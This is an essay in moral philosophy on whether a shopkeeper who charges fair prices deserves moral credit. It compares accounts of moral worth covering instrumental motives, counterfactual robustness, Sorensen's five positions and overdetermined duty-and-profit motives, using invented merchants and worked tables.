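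Otto still cares about fairness only as a means to profit. Isserow deals with cases like this by requiring a *non-instrumental* concern, meaning that the agent must care about the action's rightness, or about what makes it right, for its own sake. Rightness must then help explain the action through something the agent himself cares about, but in Otto's town it does so through what the parents care about. Any moral credit for his fair prices probably belongs to the parents, provided that they object to cheating and are not simply looking for a bargain.

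But the source of the reliability can matter. Suppose Lena knows that she overcharges when she is tempted, so she asks the inspector to check her books every week. From then on, she charges a fair price in all 100 decisions. She may be thinking only of the fine when she sets some of those prices, but she arranged the inspections because she wanted to treat her customers fairly. She deserves credit for arranging them, and arguably some for the resulting prices. The inspector makes both merchants equally reliable, but only Lena's reliability comes from her own concern for fairness. Some philosophers think this kind of reliability does matter to moral worth.

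Customers still have reason to care about reliability. A parent would do better to send a child for bread to Otto in the busiest town than to Lena before the inspections began. We often need to know what people will do, and a dependable motive helps with that whatever we think of it morally. The reliability interpretation of Kant may be tempting partly because it is easy to confuse a good reason to rely on a merchant with a good reason to give the merchant moral credit.

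### Could profit be the best motive for a merchant to have?

Not everyone accepts that these are different. *Consequentialists* hold that whether an action is right depends on how good its consequences are. A consequentialist might think we should judge motives the same way and give credit for acting on the most useful ones. Otto would then have a strong claim to credit for acting on his love of gain, since in the busiest town it produces 40 more fair prices than Lena's concern for fairness does.

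Consequentialists need not say this. Arpaly imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. A consequentialist can say that the two donations are equally desirable but that only the compassionate donor deserves much praise. Arpaly thinks the utilitarian John Stuart Mill's position allows this view. Mill held that motives do not affect whether an action is right but greatly affect how we should judge the person who does it. Consequentialists must still decide which motives count in the agent's favour.

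Some utilitarians have judged motives by their effects. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, describes several ways to do this. One is to judge a motive by the actions it is likely to produce, so that the best motives lead to the most useful actions. Another is to judge it by the intentions it gives rise to, an approach Adams finds in Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism.

Nathaniel Sharadin applies a similar idea to moral worth in "Consequentialism and Moral Worth". Philosophers often say that an action has moral worth when the agent does it for the right reasons, and they usually take these to be the reasons that make the action right. Sharadin argues that consequentialists should instead count as the right reasons whatever motives it would be best for people to have, because their theory recommends those motives. He thinks a drawback of the usual view is that we might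 sometimes, if only rarely, have a duty to act in a way that lacks moral worth.

Sharadin's proposal could favour Otto, but the best motive for merchants depends on more than their prices. A town full of people like Otto might be worse in other ways, and it would suffer if competition disappeared. But if the market is secure and love of gain does no other harm, love of gain is the better motive for a merchant, and on Sharadin's view Otto would seem to deserve the credit rather than Lena.

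Chappell (2018), in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction*, replies that Sharadin has confused two questions. One is which motives it would be best for someone to have, and Chappell calls these *fortunate*. The other is which motives reflect an orientation toward the good, so that a person might deserve praise or esteem for having them, and he calls these *fitting*. A motive can be fortunate without being fitting, because caring about the wrong things can have good effects. Fitting motives can likewise have bad effects.

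He illustrates this with an evil demon who threatens to destroy the world unless you acquire and keep the demon's own vicious motives. The demon offers you a pill that will do this. A good person cares more about the world than about the purity of her character, so she takes the pill. Afterwards she wants to corrupt the virtuous and make innocent people suffer. Her new motives are extremely fortunate, since they save the world, but they are also contemptible. The case is also a reply to Sharadin's point about cost. Chappell thinks it shows that we could have a duty to make ourselves vicious, so a theory of moral worth ought to allow for that.

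The same thing could happen to Lena on a smaller scale. Suppose she moves to the busiest town, where fair prices always pay best, and someone offers her a pill that will make her care only about profit. She knows that if she takes it, she will never overcharge a customer again, and she takes it for her customers' sake. Taking the pill may well have moral worth. But she then charges fair prices for the same reason Otto does, and it would be odd to say that she deserves more credit for each sale than she did on her good days before the pill.

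A defender of Sharadin could object that the demon case is unfair. The vicious motives are useful only because the demon rewards people for *having* them, and the actions they lead to are horrible. We could restrict the right reasons to motives that are useful because of the actions they produce, which is one of the tests Adams describes. This would exclude the motives the demon rewards but still include Otto's.

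The restriction doesn't save the proposal, because circumstances can also make an ugly motive produce right actions. Chappell points out that external incentives might make any motive fortunate. Imagine a merchant who hates the other shopkeepers in town and wants to ruin them. He finds that charging a fair price is the fastest way to take their customers, so he does it in all 100 decisions. His spite is as dependable as Otto's love of gain, and it is useful because of the actions it produces. If dependable love of gain earns credit for fair prices, dependable spite seems to earn it too, but almost nobody would want to give this merchant credit.

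Consequentialists can reject Sharadin's proposal without giving up consequentialism. Chappell thinks they can accept the usual view of the right reasons, as long as they correctly identify what makes an action right on their theory. They can also praise Otto publicly if doing so would encourage other merchants to copy his prices, even if he deserves no moral credit for them.

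## Does praise depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances?

Otto's perfect record earns him no credit, because he never cares about fairness. That leaves open whether reliability matters for someone who does care. Lena charges a child the fair price because it is fair, but she might have cheated the same child if she had been short of money that day. Some philosophers think this reduces or even removes the credit she deserves for the fair sale. Others think her credit can depend only on what she did and why.

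A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, such as "Lena would have cheated the child if she had been short of money". Philosophers often picture these alternatives as *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might have gone, and call a world *near* if it closely resembles the actual one. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, groups near worlds into *situations*. Worlds that differ only in Lena's apron belong to one situation, since the apron makes no moral difference, but a world where she is short of money belongs to another. He ignores far worlds because even Mother Teresa is a torturer in some remote possibility, and we learn nothing about her in particular from that.

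A good motive is *robust* to the extent that the agent would still have acted rightly from it in other situations. Robustness might determine whether an action has any moral worth, or only how much it has. On Arpaly's view, as Isserow describes it, anyone who does the right thing for the reasons that make it right deserves some credit, and someone whose devotion to morality lasts through hard times deserves more. In 2019 Isserow knew of nobody who denied all credit to people whose good motives were too fragile, but Fearnley has since taken that position.

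### The dog-lover

The standard case against making praise depend on counterfactuals comes from Julia Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). A fanatical dog-lover risks his life to save a group of strangers because they need saving. If his dog had been in danger at the same moment, he would have saved the dog instead, which we can assume would have been wrong. Most of us would still praise him for the rescue, since his dog was in no danger and he took a serious risk for strangers.

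The principle behind this judgement, which Isserow calls the *pertinence constraint*, is that only the motives that actually led someone to act bear on the moral worth of the action. According to Isserow, Herman and Markovits, counting anything else confuses moral worth with virtue. The dog-lover's readiness to abandon people is a flaw in his character, but it played no part in the rescue.

Fearnley (2019) gives a gentler example of the same thought in *The connection between counterfactuals and morality*. If you throw a life-vest to a drowning friend, it hardly seems to matter whether you would have jumped into the sea if you had needed to.

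Some of the cases are about people acting out of character. Ali (2020), in *Manifestations of Virtue*, discusses Roger Crisp's example of Ronnie, a malicious gangster who once saves someone from danger because he genuinely wants to help. Crisp doesn't think Ronnie would have deserved more praise if he had been disposed to help people generally. Hurka has a similar case, in which a usually cowardly soldier jumps on a grenade to save his comrades. If anything, the soldier's cowardice makes what he did more impressive.

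Not everyone would give Ronnie full credit. Ali finds in Rosalind Hursthouse's work a doubt about whether we can ascribe anything as noble as moral motivation to a really vile man, however splendid his action looks. That is a reason to doubt that Ronnie had the motive Crisp gives him, but not a reason to deny him credit if he did. Bradford Cokelet offers a reason of that second kind with the example of Randy, who doesn't value his son very much but goes to one of his soccer games. Cokelet thinks this means less, and deserves less praise, than it would from a good father. Ali replies that going to the game matters because it tells the boy that his father supports him, which Randy generally doesn't. Few right actions depend on a message in this way, and a child charged a fair price for bread is better off whatever the baker's character.

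Isserow also thinks we need a concept of moral worth that can apply to children and to people who are trying to reform. If moral worth required robustness, it would mostly belong to people who were already fairly good. A merchant who has cheated customers for years might make his first honest sale because he is ashamed of himself. He could easily have lost his nerve, but his sale is the sort of action we want to single out for praise.

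### What a counterfactual can reveal

Counterfactuals do sometimes seem to change our judgements, and Isserow tries to explain why. Suppose we don't yet know why she jumped into the rapids to rescue the poodle. When she gets back to the bank, someone refuses to praise her, saying she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. That may be true, but it is a silly reason to withhold praise. If she wouldn't have jumped in had no one been watching, however, that does seem to take away her credit.

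For Isserow, the remark about the audience matters only as evidence that the agent wanted acclaim, and she loses the credit because of that motive. We might have learned of it from her diary instead, without needing the counterfactual. The remark about the Great Dane shows only that there were limits to what she would do for a dog, not that she had a bad motive.

This handles both remarks well, but a counterfactual can also reveal how *strong* a motive is. Suppose the critic says that Isserow wouldn't have jumped in had the water been one degree colder. This doesn't suggest that she wanted acclaim. It suggests that she cared about the dog very little, and how much she cared is as much a fact about her actual motives as what she cared about. The pertinence constraint therefore doesn't exclude evidence of weakness. Whether weakness reduces moral worth is a separate question. (Isserow's own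 theory requires the agent to act competently from a morally relevant concern, and it sets no minimum strength for that concern.)

It may also be impossible to say what a motive is without saying something about what it would lead someone to do. Ali describes a man called Alp who badly wants to make you laugh. He notices how much he wants this and becomes so nervous that he blurts out a joke he had resolved never to repeat. His desire caused him to tell the joke, but only by making him nervous, so he seems to have told it by accident. For the desire to guide what he did, he would presumably have had to be able to respond to it sensibly, for instance by keeping quiet if he thought the joke was bad, and this already involves some facts about what he would have done. Sorensen similarly allows that it may be impossible to be moved to rescue someone unless you would also do it in at least a few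 other situations. So even defenders of the pertinence constraint may have to accept that having a motive at all requires a little robustness.

### Sorensen's five positions

Sorensen thinks counterfactual situations matter in their own right, not just as evidence. His main example is Oskar Schindler, the war profiteer who saved hundreds of his Jewish factory workers from the Nazis. In many other situations Schindler might have done nothing for them. Sorensen distinguishes five views of how much that matters.

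On *Strong Actualism*, only the actual situation counts. On *Moderate Actualism*, other situations count too, but the actual one counts most. *Equalism* gives every situation the same weight. On *Moderate Possibilism*, at least one counterfactual situation counts more than the actual one, and on *Strong Possibilism*, the actual situation doesn't count.

Sorensen offers an argument for Strong Possibilism, though the view sounds absurd. We test drivers under standard conditions because an ordinary day on the road depends too much on traffic and luck, and perhaps we should assess motives the same way. But he objects that it would be very strange if a driver's actual accidents had no bearing on her driving ability, or if actual cruelty had no bearing on moral worth.

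Sorensen defends Moderate Actualism, so he has to show that the actual situation counts for more than other possible ones. He compares Schindler with Julius Madritsch, another factory owner, who on Sorensen's reading of the novelist Thomas Keneally might have attempted a rescue in easier circumstances. Schindler seems more praiseworthy because he actually attempted one. But he might also have been more disposed to do it, so Sorensen invents a case in which two people are equally disposed to attempt a rescue. Veronica and Wendy are both near a drowning toddler, but trees block their view. Each would attempt a rescue if she saw the child, and the wind is equally likely to move the trees out of either woman's way. It happens to clear Veronica's view, and she saves the toddler. Sorensen thinks Veronica deserves more credit than Wendy, and that she would deserve more even if the toddler had turned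 out to be a large doll.

Sorensen also has to show that counterfactual situations matter to some extent when we judge moral worth. Suppose Xavier and Yves both rescue a toddler, but Xavier would have done so in all the other situations we are considering and Yves in none. Sorensen thinks Xavier is morally worthier. Now suppose the rescue is so dangerous that neither man attempts it. Xavier would have helped in every other situation, while Yves wouldn't have helped even if it had required almost no sacrifice. Sorensen thinks Xavier is still far worthier.

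Sorensen argues that Schindler's credit is limited in the same way. Schindler loved risk, and he might have lost interest if saving his workers had been dull. He also needed a moral conversion to act as he did, and it would not have happened in many similar situations. Ignoring those situations would give luck too much weight. Sorensen imagines Zander, who would be cruel and callous in every situation except one, in which he would be kind to a stranger. If that situation is the actual one and we consider no others, we have to call Zander morally worthy.

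Much of this concerns how good these people are. Sorensen's definition of moral worth covers that, because he means the admiration someone deserves as an agent, given their motives, intentions and traits. His cases show less about the moral worth of a single action. We can agree that Zander is a terrible person and still give him credit for one kind act, if he really was moved by the stranger's need. And when Xavier and Yves both stay on the bank, Xavier is clearly the more virtuous man, but neither has carried out a rescue that he could deserve credit for.

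### Adding up situations

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the five positions can rank people differently. Lena and another shopkeeper, Nora, each sell a child a loaf at the fair price today. Lena does it because it is fair. Nora is worried about her debts and does it only to avoid losing a customer. Of ten other situations they might have been in, there are six in which Lena would have charged the fair price because it was fair, and nine in which Nora would have done so for that reason. For each shopkeeper, we add up the weights of the situations in which fairness motivates her.

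| Position | Weight of actual situation | Weight of each other situation | Lena | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Actualism | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate Actualism | 5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Equalism | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Moderate Possibilism | 1 | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| Strong Possibilism | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Lena scores higher on both kinds of actualism, and Nora scores higher on everything else. But Lena leads on Moderate Actualism only because the actual situation has a weight of 5. With a weight of 3 they would tie at 9, and with a weight of 2 Nora would lead by 9 to 8.

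Sorensen doesn't give a number for how much the actual situation counts. He thinks it counts considerably more than any other single situation, though enough others together can outweigh it. The table weights the other situations equally, but he would give more weight to those close to the actual one, and perhaps to those in which the agent's motives are especially good or evil. If closeness and frequency conflict, he suspects that Schindler's admirability is "more about the near than the many".

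The sum also reveals a problem, because every position except Strong Actualism gives Nora points even though fairness had nothing to do with her sale today. Those points may be a good reason to think well of Nora, but not to credit her for *that* sale. Sorensen considers a weaker view that would avoid this problem by counting counterfactual situations only if the agent actually has a related good motive. He rejects it because of the case in which neither Xavier nor Yves attempts a rescue. That case contains no right action, so the weaker view still looks better as an account of moral worth.

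### Fearnley on degrees of praise

On Fearnley's theory, an action has moral worth only if the agent does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and would also have done so in a range of similar circumstances. Once she has passed this threshold, she deserves more praise the more of these circumstances she would have acted well in. Nora deserves no praise for today's sale, however honest she usually is. Whether Lena deserves any depends on where the threshold lies.

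Fearnley argues that a theory of moral worth should explain why some right actions deserve more praise than others. On Markovits's view, an action is heroic if most of the people praising it wouldn't have had the moral strength to do it. Fearnley objects that a dangerous rescue by Wonder Woman is just as praiseworthy even if Superman would have done the same. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder look instead at how strong a desire for the good the agent shows in acting.

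Fearnley tests Arpaly and Schroeder's view on two colleagues, Lola and Kirke, who each receive a £500 bonus and give it to UNICEF for the right reasons. Lola gives hers away at once, while Kirke badly wants to keep the money and paces about for hours first. Fearnley supposes that Kirke's concern for the right-making features has a strength of 50 and his desire to keep the money a strength of 49. Lola's concern has a strength of only 40, but she has no desire to keep the money. On this view, Kirke deserves more credit because his concern is stronger. Fearnley thinks this penalises Lola for not being tempted, especially if people can do something about their selfish desires.

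Fearnley proposes that we measure robustness instead. On her numbers, two more points of temptation would have made Kirke keep the money, whereas Lola would have needed more than 40. If we vary only temptation, Lola's generosity is much more robust. This result is sensible, but it fits poorly with another of Fearnley's examples, in which Jane deserves more praise than John for baking a friend a birthday cake because Jane was recently bereaved. If John would have baked his cake even while grieving, his motive could be just as robust as Jane's, and on Fearnley's theory he would deserve just as much praise, even though only Jane actually had to overcome grief.

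Another problem arises when Fearnley considers whether we favour Lola only because we assume she is a better person than Kirke. To rule this out, she asks us to suppose that Lola has a rather poor character and gives the money away on an uncharacteristic urge to relieve suffering. Fearnley thinks Lola is still just as praiseworthy. But Lola might easily not have had this urge. If the bonus had arrived a day later, she might have spent it on herself, so it is hard to see how her action could be very robust.

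Fearnley can answer by holding Lola's urge fixed. We would ask whether the urge would still have led her to give if she had been tired or hungry or had mislaid her debit card, and ignore circumstances in which she never felt it. This fits Fearnley's remark that she is measuring the robustness of one motive rather than a person's overall disposition to act well. It is also her best answer to the charge that she confuses moral worth with virtue, because someone with a poor character can have one strong motive. But her definition refers to what the agent *would do* in other circumstances, and it doesn't exclude those in which the motive never arises.

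### Nearby or normal circumstances?

Fearnley accepts that many counterfactuals are irrelevant to praise. In one example, Aisha runs a marathon for charity. If she had fallen at the start line and broken her ankle, she would have lost her motivation and dropped out. This happens in a nearby possible world, since a badly placed shoelace could have caused the fall, but it would be ridiculous to think less of her run because of that. It might be different if she would have stayed at home had she been unable to wear her favourite running top.

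Fearnley replaces near worlds with *normal* worlds because a small change can make it much harder to do the right thing. "Normal" can mean what usually happens, such as wet winters in Scotland, or what is supposed to happen, such as people keeping promises and alarm clocks ringing on time. A world is normal to the extent that it fits the actual world's norms of both kinds. People don't normally break an ankle at the start of a marathon, so Aisha's reaction to a broken ankle doesn't count.

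Fearnley chose normal worlds because they typically don't demand much more of the agent, but sometimes they do. In a hospital near the front line, shelling may be normal. A nurse there who sits up with a frightened patient on a quiet night might have fled under fire, but that seems as irrelevant to her kindness as the broken ankle is to Aisha's run. Abnormal circumstances can also reveal a lot about an agent. Hardly anyone reminds Lena of her sister, but if she would cheat any customer who did, her concern for fairness has a strange gap. It would be simpler to consider all circumstances, normal or not, in which doing the right thing is not much harder than it actually was.

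This change would also help with the dog-lover. Fearnley replies that a dog and a group of strangers don't normally need saving at the same moment, so we can ignore what he would do if they did. In a footnote, she considers a version in which he walks his dog in a park where dogs and hikers often fall into dangerous water, so that such an emergency would be normal. She says he would still save the strangers in plenty of other normal worlds, so his choosing the dog in a few "would not make much difference" to how much praise he deserves. But she concedes by this that it would make *some* difference. He would then deserve slightly less credit for the same rescue, from the same motive, because he walks his dog in a more dangerous park. Nobody who shares Isserow's reaction to the original case will accept that. If we ignored circumstances in which the right action would demand far more of him,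 his choice of the dog wouldn't affect how much praise he deserves in either version.

### Devoted parents and reformed gangsters

Isserow has another case against robustness. Some parents are so devoted to their children that they would do wrong for them, for example by refusing to let them make a tiny sacrifice that would greatly benefit many less fortunate children. We still praise these parents when they rightly make a huge sacrifice for a child. Isserow concludes that praise doesn't depend on robustness.

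Fearnley replies that Isserow uses the wrong test, and that we should ask whether the parents would make the same sacrifice, for the same reasons, in other normal circumstances where it was *still right*. They almost certainly would, so they deserve praise. It doesn't matter what they would do if helping their children were wrong.

The reply works against Isserow's example, but it gives up much of what made robustness attractive. Fearnley introduces her theory with Kant's complaint at 4:390 that non-moral motives often lead to actions contrary to duty. Her test can't detect that fault, because it measures only whether a motive is strong enough to produce right action, and leaves out what the motive would lead someone to do when the same action would be wrong. Herman's passer-by helps an artist carry her painting and would just as happily help a thief. If his desire to help is strong, he will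 help struggling artists in every normal circumstance where he should, and so will easily pass Fearnley's test.

She also faces the objection that requiring robustness makes moral worth too hard to achieve. She answers that the threshold is moderate and that only normal worlds count, so moral worth doesn't require that someone would act rightly in every circumstance. She doesn't say how many normal worlds are enough and doubts that anyone could.

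A moderate threshold still excludes some people we would want to praise. Crisp's gangster wants to help, just once, and saves someone for that person's sake. If slightly different weather or a slightly worse mood would have stopped him, Fearnley has to say that he deserves no moral credit. She would say that such a rescue is almost an accident. That might be fair if his mood had produced the rescue, but his wish to help produced it. It seems more reasonable to give him a little credit than none, as Arpaly's view allows.

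Fearnley is closer to Isserow than all this suggests. In her conclusion she calls counterfactuals an "epistemic tool" and adds that their truth isn't what gives an action moral worth. We use them to find out how strong the agent's motive was. Isserow says much the same about the remark that nobody was watching, except that there we use the counterfactual to find out what the agent was after. If Fearnley means this, she could replace the requirement about other worlds in her definition with a requirement that the actual motive be strong enough. The pertinence constraint would allow that, and the dispute would then be about how strong a good motive has to be.

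At the end, though, Fearnley wonders whether to go in the opposite direction. Suppose Lola is about to click the button that sends her £500 to UNICEF when the ceiling falls in and kills her. She would have given the money in every normal world, but she gave nothing in the actual one. Fearnley suggests that if we find it unfair to deny her credit, perhaps what people do in the actual world isn't essential to moral worth. That would take her to something like Strong Possibilism. But in the actual world Lola had decided to give and was reaching for the mouse. We can admire her for that without asking what she does in other worlds, much as Kant thought a good will keeps its value when bad luck stops it from achieving anything.

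### What customers can rely on

Philip Pettit has a different reason to care about what people would have done. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that some of the goods we receive from other people depend on it. You get the benefit of truth-telling whenever someone tells you the truth, but as Pettit explains in *Restating the claims* (2018), you enjoy their *honesty* only if they are also disposed to tell you the truth in different circumstances. This requirement applies only while you still need the truth, no weightier consideration gets in the way, and the person remains able to tell it. Love and respect require similar dispositions.

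Pettit thinks we want this assurance even against things that are very unlikely to happen. He explains why by distinguishing probability from *security*. We want a vaccine because it makes an illness less probable. But when a benefit depends on someone else's choices, we also want protection in case that person changes their mind, which is why we are glad of the law's protection even among people who mean us well. Honest people give us some of this protection because they don't work out on each occasion whether a lie would benefit them, whereas an opportunist is honest with us only as long as the truth suits him.

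On Pettit's view, a parent who sends a child to Otto's shop in the busiest town gets a fair price but not honesty. Otto would consider cheating the child if it paid, but the market protects the child.

Pettit also comes close to a claim about moral worth. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains that Pettit distinguishes *acts* from *actions*. If an opportunist and an honest woman both tell you the truth, they perform the same right act. Their actions differ, because she is making sure that you hear the truth while he is looking after himself, and only her action is good. If we gave credit for good actions in this sense, robustness would be part of moral worth.

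But Pettit is explaining what honesty does for the person who receives it, and someone can deserve credit without providing that security. Suppose Lena is strongly tempted to overcharge a child and only just decides not to, because it would be unfair. The child could not have relied on her, but Lena still seems to deserve some credit, since she charged the fair price for the right reason.

Someone could also provide the security and deserve no credit. Hurley imagines a stranger who has been conditioned as in *A Clockwork Orange* and now does you favours even more reliably than your friends do. Hurley wouldn't count the stranger as a friend, and he concludes that there is more to friendship than robust favours. If we conditioned a shopkeeper in the same way to charge fair prices, his customers would be as safe from overcharging as anyone could make them, but he would deserve no praise for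 it.

Pettit allows that a disposition can protect you in today's dealings, however they go, without being very stable over time. Lena may treat a child with real honesty on one of her good days, when it doesn't cross her mind to cheat, and then cheat another child the following week. A parent deciding where to send a child next week needs to know that, but someone deciding whether Lena deserves credit for today's sale does not.

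## What if duty and profit both move the shopkeeper?

Otto charges fair prices only for the profit, while Lena, when she charges them, does so because they are fair. Ida has both motives, as many real merchants do. She thinks it is wrong to take advantage of a child who doesn't know the price of coffee, but she also wants the child's parents to keep using her shop. Either motive alone would make her charge the fair price. She acts on both, but only one seems to earn credit, so it is unclear whether she deserves any.

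Philosophers call an action like Ida's *overdetermined*. Fearnley uses the word for cases in which someone has two or more independent motives for doing the right thing, any one of which would have been enough without the others. Motives that are enough only together don't count. Suppose the wholesale price of coffee falls, so that last month's price is no longer fair, and working out a new price list takes a whole evening. Ida would do it just to be fair, or just to keep her customers. Emil, who is lazier, would do it only because he has both reasons, so his motives are mixed but his action is not overdetermined.

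Kant does not discuss such cases in the *Groundwork*, but many readers have inferred from his example of the grieving helper that a supporting inclination always removes an action's moral worth. Nicol (2000) points out in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis* that, on this view, a greedy shopkeeper who treats her customers fairly from duty, against her desire for profit, would deserve credit every time. A shopkeeper with the same sense of duty who also felt kindly towards her customers might never deserve any.

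### Henson's battle citation and fitness report

In "What Kant Might Have Said" (1979), Richard Henson tried to make sense of Kant's position by distinguishing two kinds of credit, to which he gave military names. A fitness report assesses whether an officer is in good condition to serve, while a battle citation honours what he did in combat.

Banham (2011), in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, explains the two models. On the *battle-citation* model, we credit someone for winning a significant struggle against evil, so respect for duty must be her only motive for acting rightly. On the *fitness-report* model, we credit her for being in a fit moral condition when she acted. This requires only that respect for duty was present and would have been enough on its own for her to act rightly, whatever other motives she had.

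Ida gets a good fitness report for selling coffee at the fair price, but no battle citation, because she had no temptation to overcome. She could earn a citation if she badly wanted to overcharge a rich tourist who would never come back, but charged him the fair price anyway.

Henson thought Kant used the battle-citation model in the *Groundwork* and the other model in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, published twelve years later. He thought Kant was inconsistent because he hadn't thought enough about overdetermination. Henson also used the distinction between the models to answer Schiller's joke about the man who worries because he enjoys helping his friends. As Banham explains the reply, the joke succeeds only if Kant held both that a supporting inclination removes an action's moral worth and that it is a moral defect not to perform actions that have moral worth. Henson found only the first claim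 in the *Groundwork* and only the second in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. On the battle-citation model, moral worth is an honour, like a citation, and we have no duty to get into situations where we could earn it.

This answers Schiller, since Kant no longer has to advise anyone to despise his friends. It helps Ida less, because she still gets no credit on the model Henson finds in the *Groundwork*, though she may have no reason to wish for a struggle. Her fair price has moral worth only if the fitness report is a good account of moral worth.

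### Herman on cooperating motives

Herman argued that it is not. Her 1981 article, which contains the art thief, was partly a reply to Henson. In a passage that Fearnley quotes, she writes that as circumstances change, we may expect two motives to require different and "at times, incompatible" actions. Ida's motives agree while she has competitors. If the other shops closed, her interest in money would favour overcharging. If that interest were stronger than her concern for fairness, she would cheat the child, with the same two motives that now lead her to treat the child fairly. Herman concludes that when such a person does right, it is only because her motives happen to agree.

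Henson would answer that Ida's sense of duty was sufficient by itself. This could mean that duty would have been enough without the other motive, which doesn't remove Herman's worry. It could also mean that duty would have prevailed over any inclination, however strong. Simmons explains that Herman rejects this second reading because only a virtuous person has such a motive, so moral worth would become the same thing as virtue.

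Herman's own solution depends on which motive the agent acts *on*. She relies on the Incorporation Thesis, the view that an incentive moves us only if we adopt it as a reason. In *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Banham describes her as requiring duty to be the effective ground of the action, whatever else is present. Ida can therefore look forward to the extra business, as long as she doesn't treat it as a reason for charging the fair price. Nicol quotes Herman as accepting overdetermination "with respect to incentives, not motives".

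Some philosophers find it hard to understand how two motives can favour an action when only one of them produces it. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, quotes Lewis White Beck, who saw "an open contradiction" in this claim. Noa Latham made a similar criticism of Herman and concluded that we should take Kant literally, so that an action has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive. But we seem able to set a motive aside. For example, a judge may be pleased that the law favours her friend and still decide the case only on the law.

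The more serious problem is that Herman's solution doesn't cover Ida's case. It gives credit to a merchant who is merely glad to have the business, whereas Ida charges the fair price partly to get it. Nicol makes this objection when she distinguishes weak overdetermination, in which the agent has other inclinations but doesn't act on them, from strong overdetermination, in which the agent acts on them too. She thinks Herman solves only the problem of weak overdetermination.

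Herman's objection to Henson may also prove too much. Imagine a merchant who cares about fairness as much as Ida does but has no interest in winning business. She too would cheat if the temptation were strong enough. Herman wouldn't deny her credit on that ground, because Herman counts the strength to resist temptation as virtue. Ida's wish for business doesn't weaken her concern for fairness, so it is hard to see why it should deny her the credit that the other merchant gets.

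### The politician at the food bank

Fearnley compares three possible answers using the example of a politician who volunteers at a food bank. She wants to relieve the suffering of less fortunate people, and she knows that being seen there will help her career. Either motive alone would be enough to make her volunteer.

One answer is that an overdetermined action always has moral worth if at least one of its motives is a response to the reasons that make the action right. Fearnley thinks Arpaly and Markovits are committed to this, because they require the agent to act for those reasons and don't forbid her to have others. Markovits comes closest to saying so in a footnote, where she allows some nonmoral motives if the agent is also "fully motivated" by the right reasons.

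Fearnley rejects this answer for Herman's reason. Suppose the politician had pushed through welfare cuts that drove many people to food banks. On the day of her visit, she learns that the newspapers will call her a hypocrite instead of running their flattering story. Fearnley thinks that if she would then stay at home, her original visit was right somewhat by accident, because it depended on the press being friendly.

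According to Fearnley, Stratton-Lake concludes in *Kant, Duty and Moral Worth* that no overdetermined action has moral worth. He agrees with Herman that some of these actions are only accidentally right, and he sees no plausible way to tell them from the rest. But if some overdetermined actions aren't accidentally right, the difficulty of identifying them is a poor reason to deny credit for all of them. Fearnley objects that someone who helps a friend move house, both because she promised and because she enjoys helping, would deserve no credit on this view.

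She herself holds that some overdetermined actions have moral worth, namely those that meet her general requirement that the good motive be robust. The politician deserves credit if her desire to relieve suffering would have led her to the food bank in enough other normal circumstances.

This compromise is reasonable, but it depends on which circumstances we count. A hostile press may be normal for a politician, yet it makes volunteering much harder than it actually was. If we leave out circumstances that demand far more of the agent, as we should for the dog-lover, we should ask what the politician would have done on an ordinary day with no reporters. Since her action is overdetermined, she would still have volunteered. The "some" answer is then very close to the "all" answer.

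### Removing the profit motive or turning it against duty

We can therefore test whether Ida depended on her wish for customers by asking either what she would have done without that wish or what she would have done if it had favoured overcharging. Fearnley credits the point to Benjamin Ferguson, who noticed that Herman uses only the second test.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trouble of working out a new price list counts as 10 against doing it. A shopkeeper does the work only if the motives for it add up to more than everything against it. In the last column, the other shops have closed, so the desire for profit counts against lowering the price.

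| Merchant | Concern for fairness | Desire for profit | Both in favour | Profit motive removed | Profit motive opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 70 | 50 | Fair price | Fair price | Fair price |
| Ida | 30 | 50 | Fair price | Fair price | Overcharges |
| Emil | 6 | 6 | Fair price | Overcharges | Overcharges |
| Otto | 0 | 50 | Fair price | Overcharges | Overcharges |

Greta and Ida both act from overdetermined motives, but only Greta passes both tests. Ida passes the first, because 30 is more than 10. She fails the second, because the trouble and the desire for profit now add up to 60.

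Simmons would decide against Ida. He discusses a shopkeeper whose moral motive would be enough if the profit motive were absent but not if it were opposed, and says her real principle is to be honest unless dishonesty is more profitable. In his later book on religion, Kant holds that everyone has both the moral law and self-love as incentives, and that a person is good or evil depending on which she makes the condition of the other. He argues that she can't treat them as equals, because she would then be good and evil at once. Simmons therefore thinks Henson and Herman are mistaken to picture duty as a pull that may be stronger or weaker than other pulls. The table relies on the same picture.

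Fearnley defends the second test differently. The politician treats her career as a *reason* to volunteer, so it is fair to consider cases where she still cares about her career but it gives her a reason not to volunteer.

Such cases show how Ida ranks fairness against profit, but her ranking made no difference to what she did today. The second test also has no definite result until we say how much money is at stake. On these numbers, Ida would resist any temptation weaker than 20, which might cover most of her chances to cheat a child. The first test is a better guide to whether today's fair price depended on her wish for customers, though we learn more about her character from the second.

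Ferguson (2012) argues in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* that the answer depends largely on Kant's theory of freedom. If every motive we have always exerts some causal influence, Herman's account fails, and so does her criticism of Henson. But Ferguson thinks we could still say when duty determines an action despite other motives, so we wouldn't have to follow Latham in requiring duty to be the only motive.

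Emil and Otto each fail both tests, though Otto doesn't care about fairness at all, and Emil would have stayed in his armchair if he hadn't cared a little. In one way fairness mattered more to Emil's action than to Ida's, since Ida would have done the work for the money anyway. *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions* defends the view that an action can have moral worth even if the agent's good motives wouldn't have been enough on their own to produce it. On this view, we weigh the total goodness of the motives against their total badness, taking into account each motive's aim and strength. If wanting custom is neither good nor bad, it subtracts nothing, and Emil deserves a little credit. That seems right, though it's harder to say how much a bad motive, such as spite towards a rival, should subtract.

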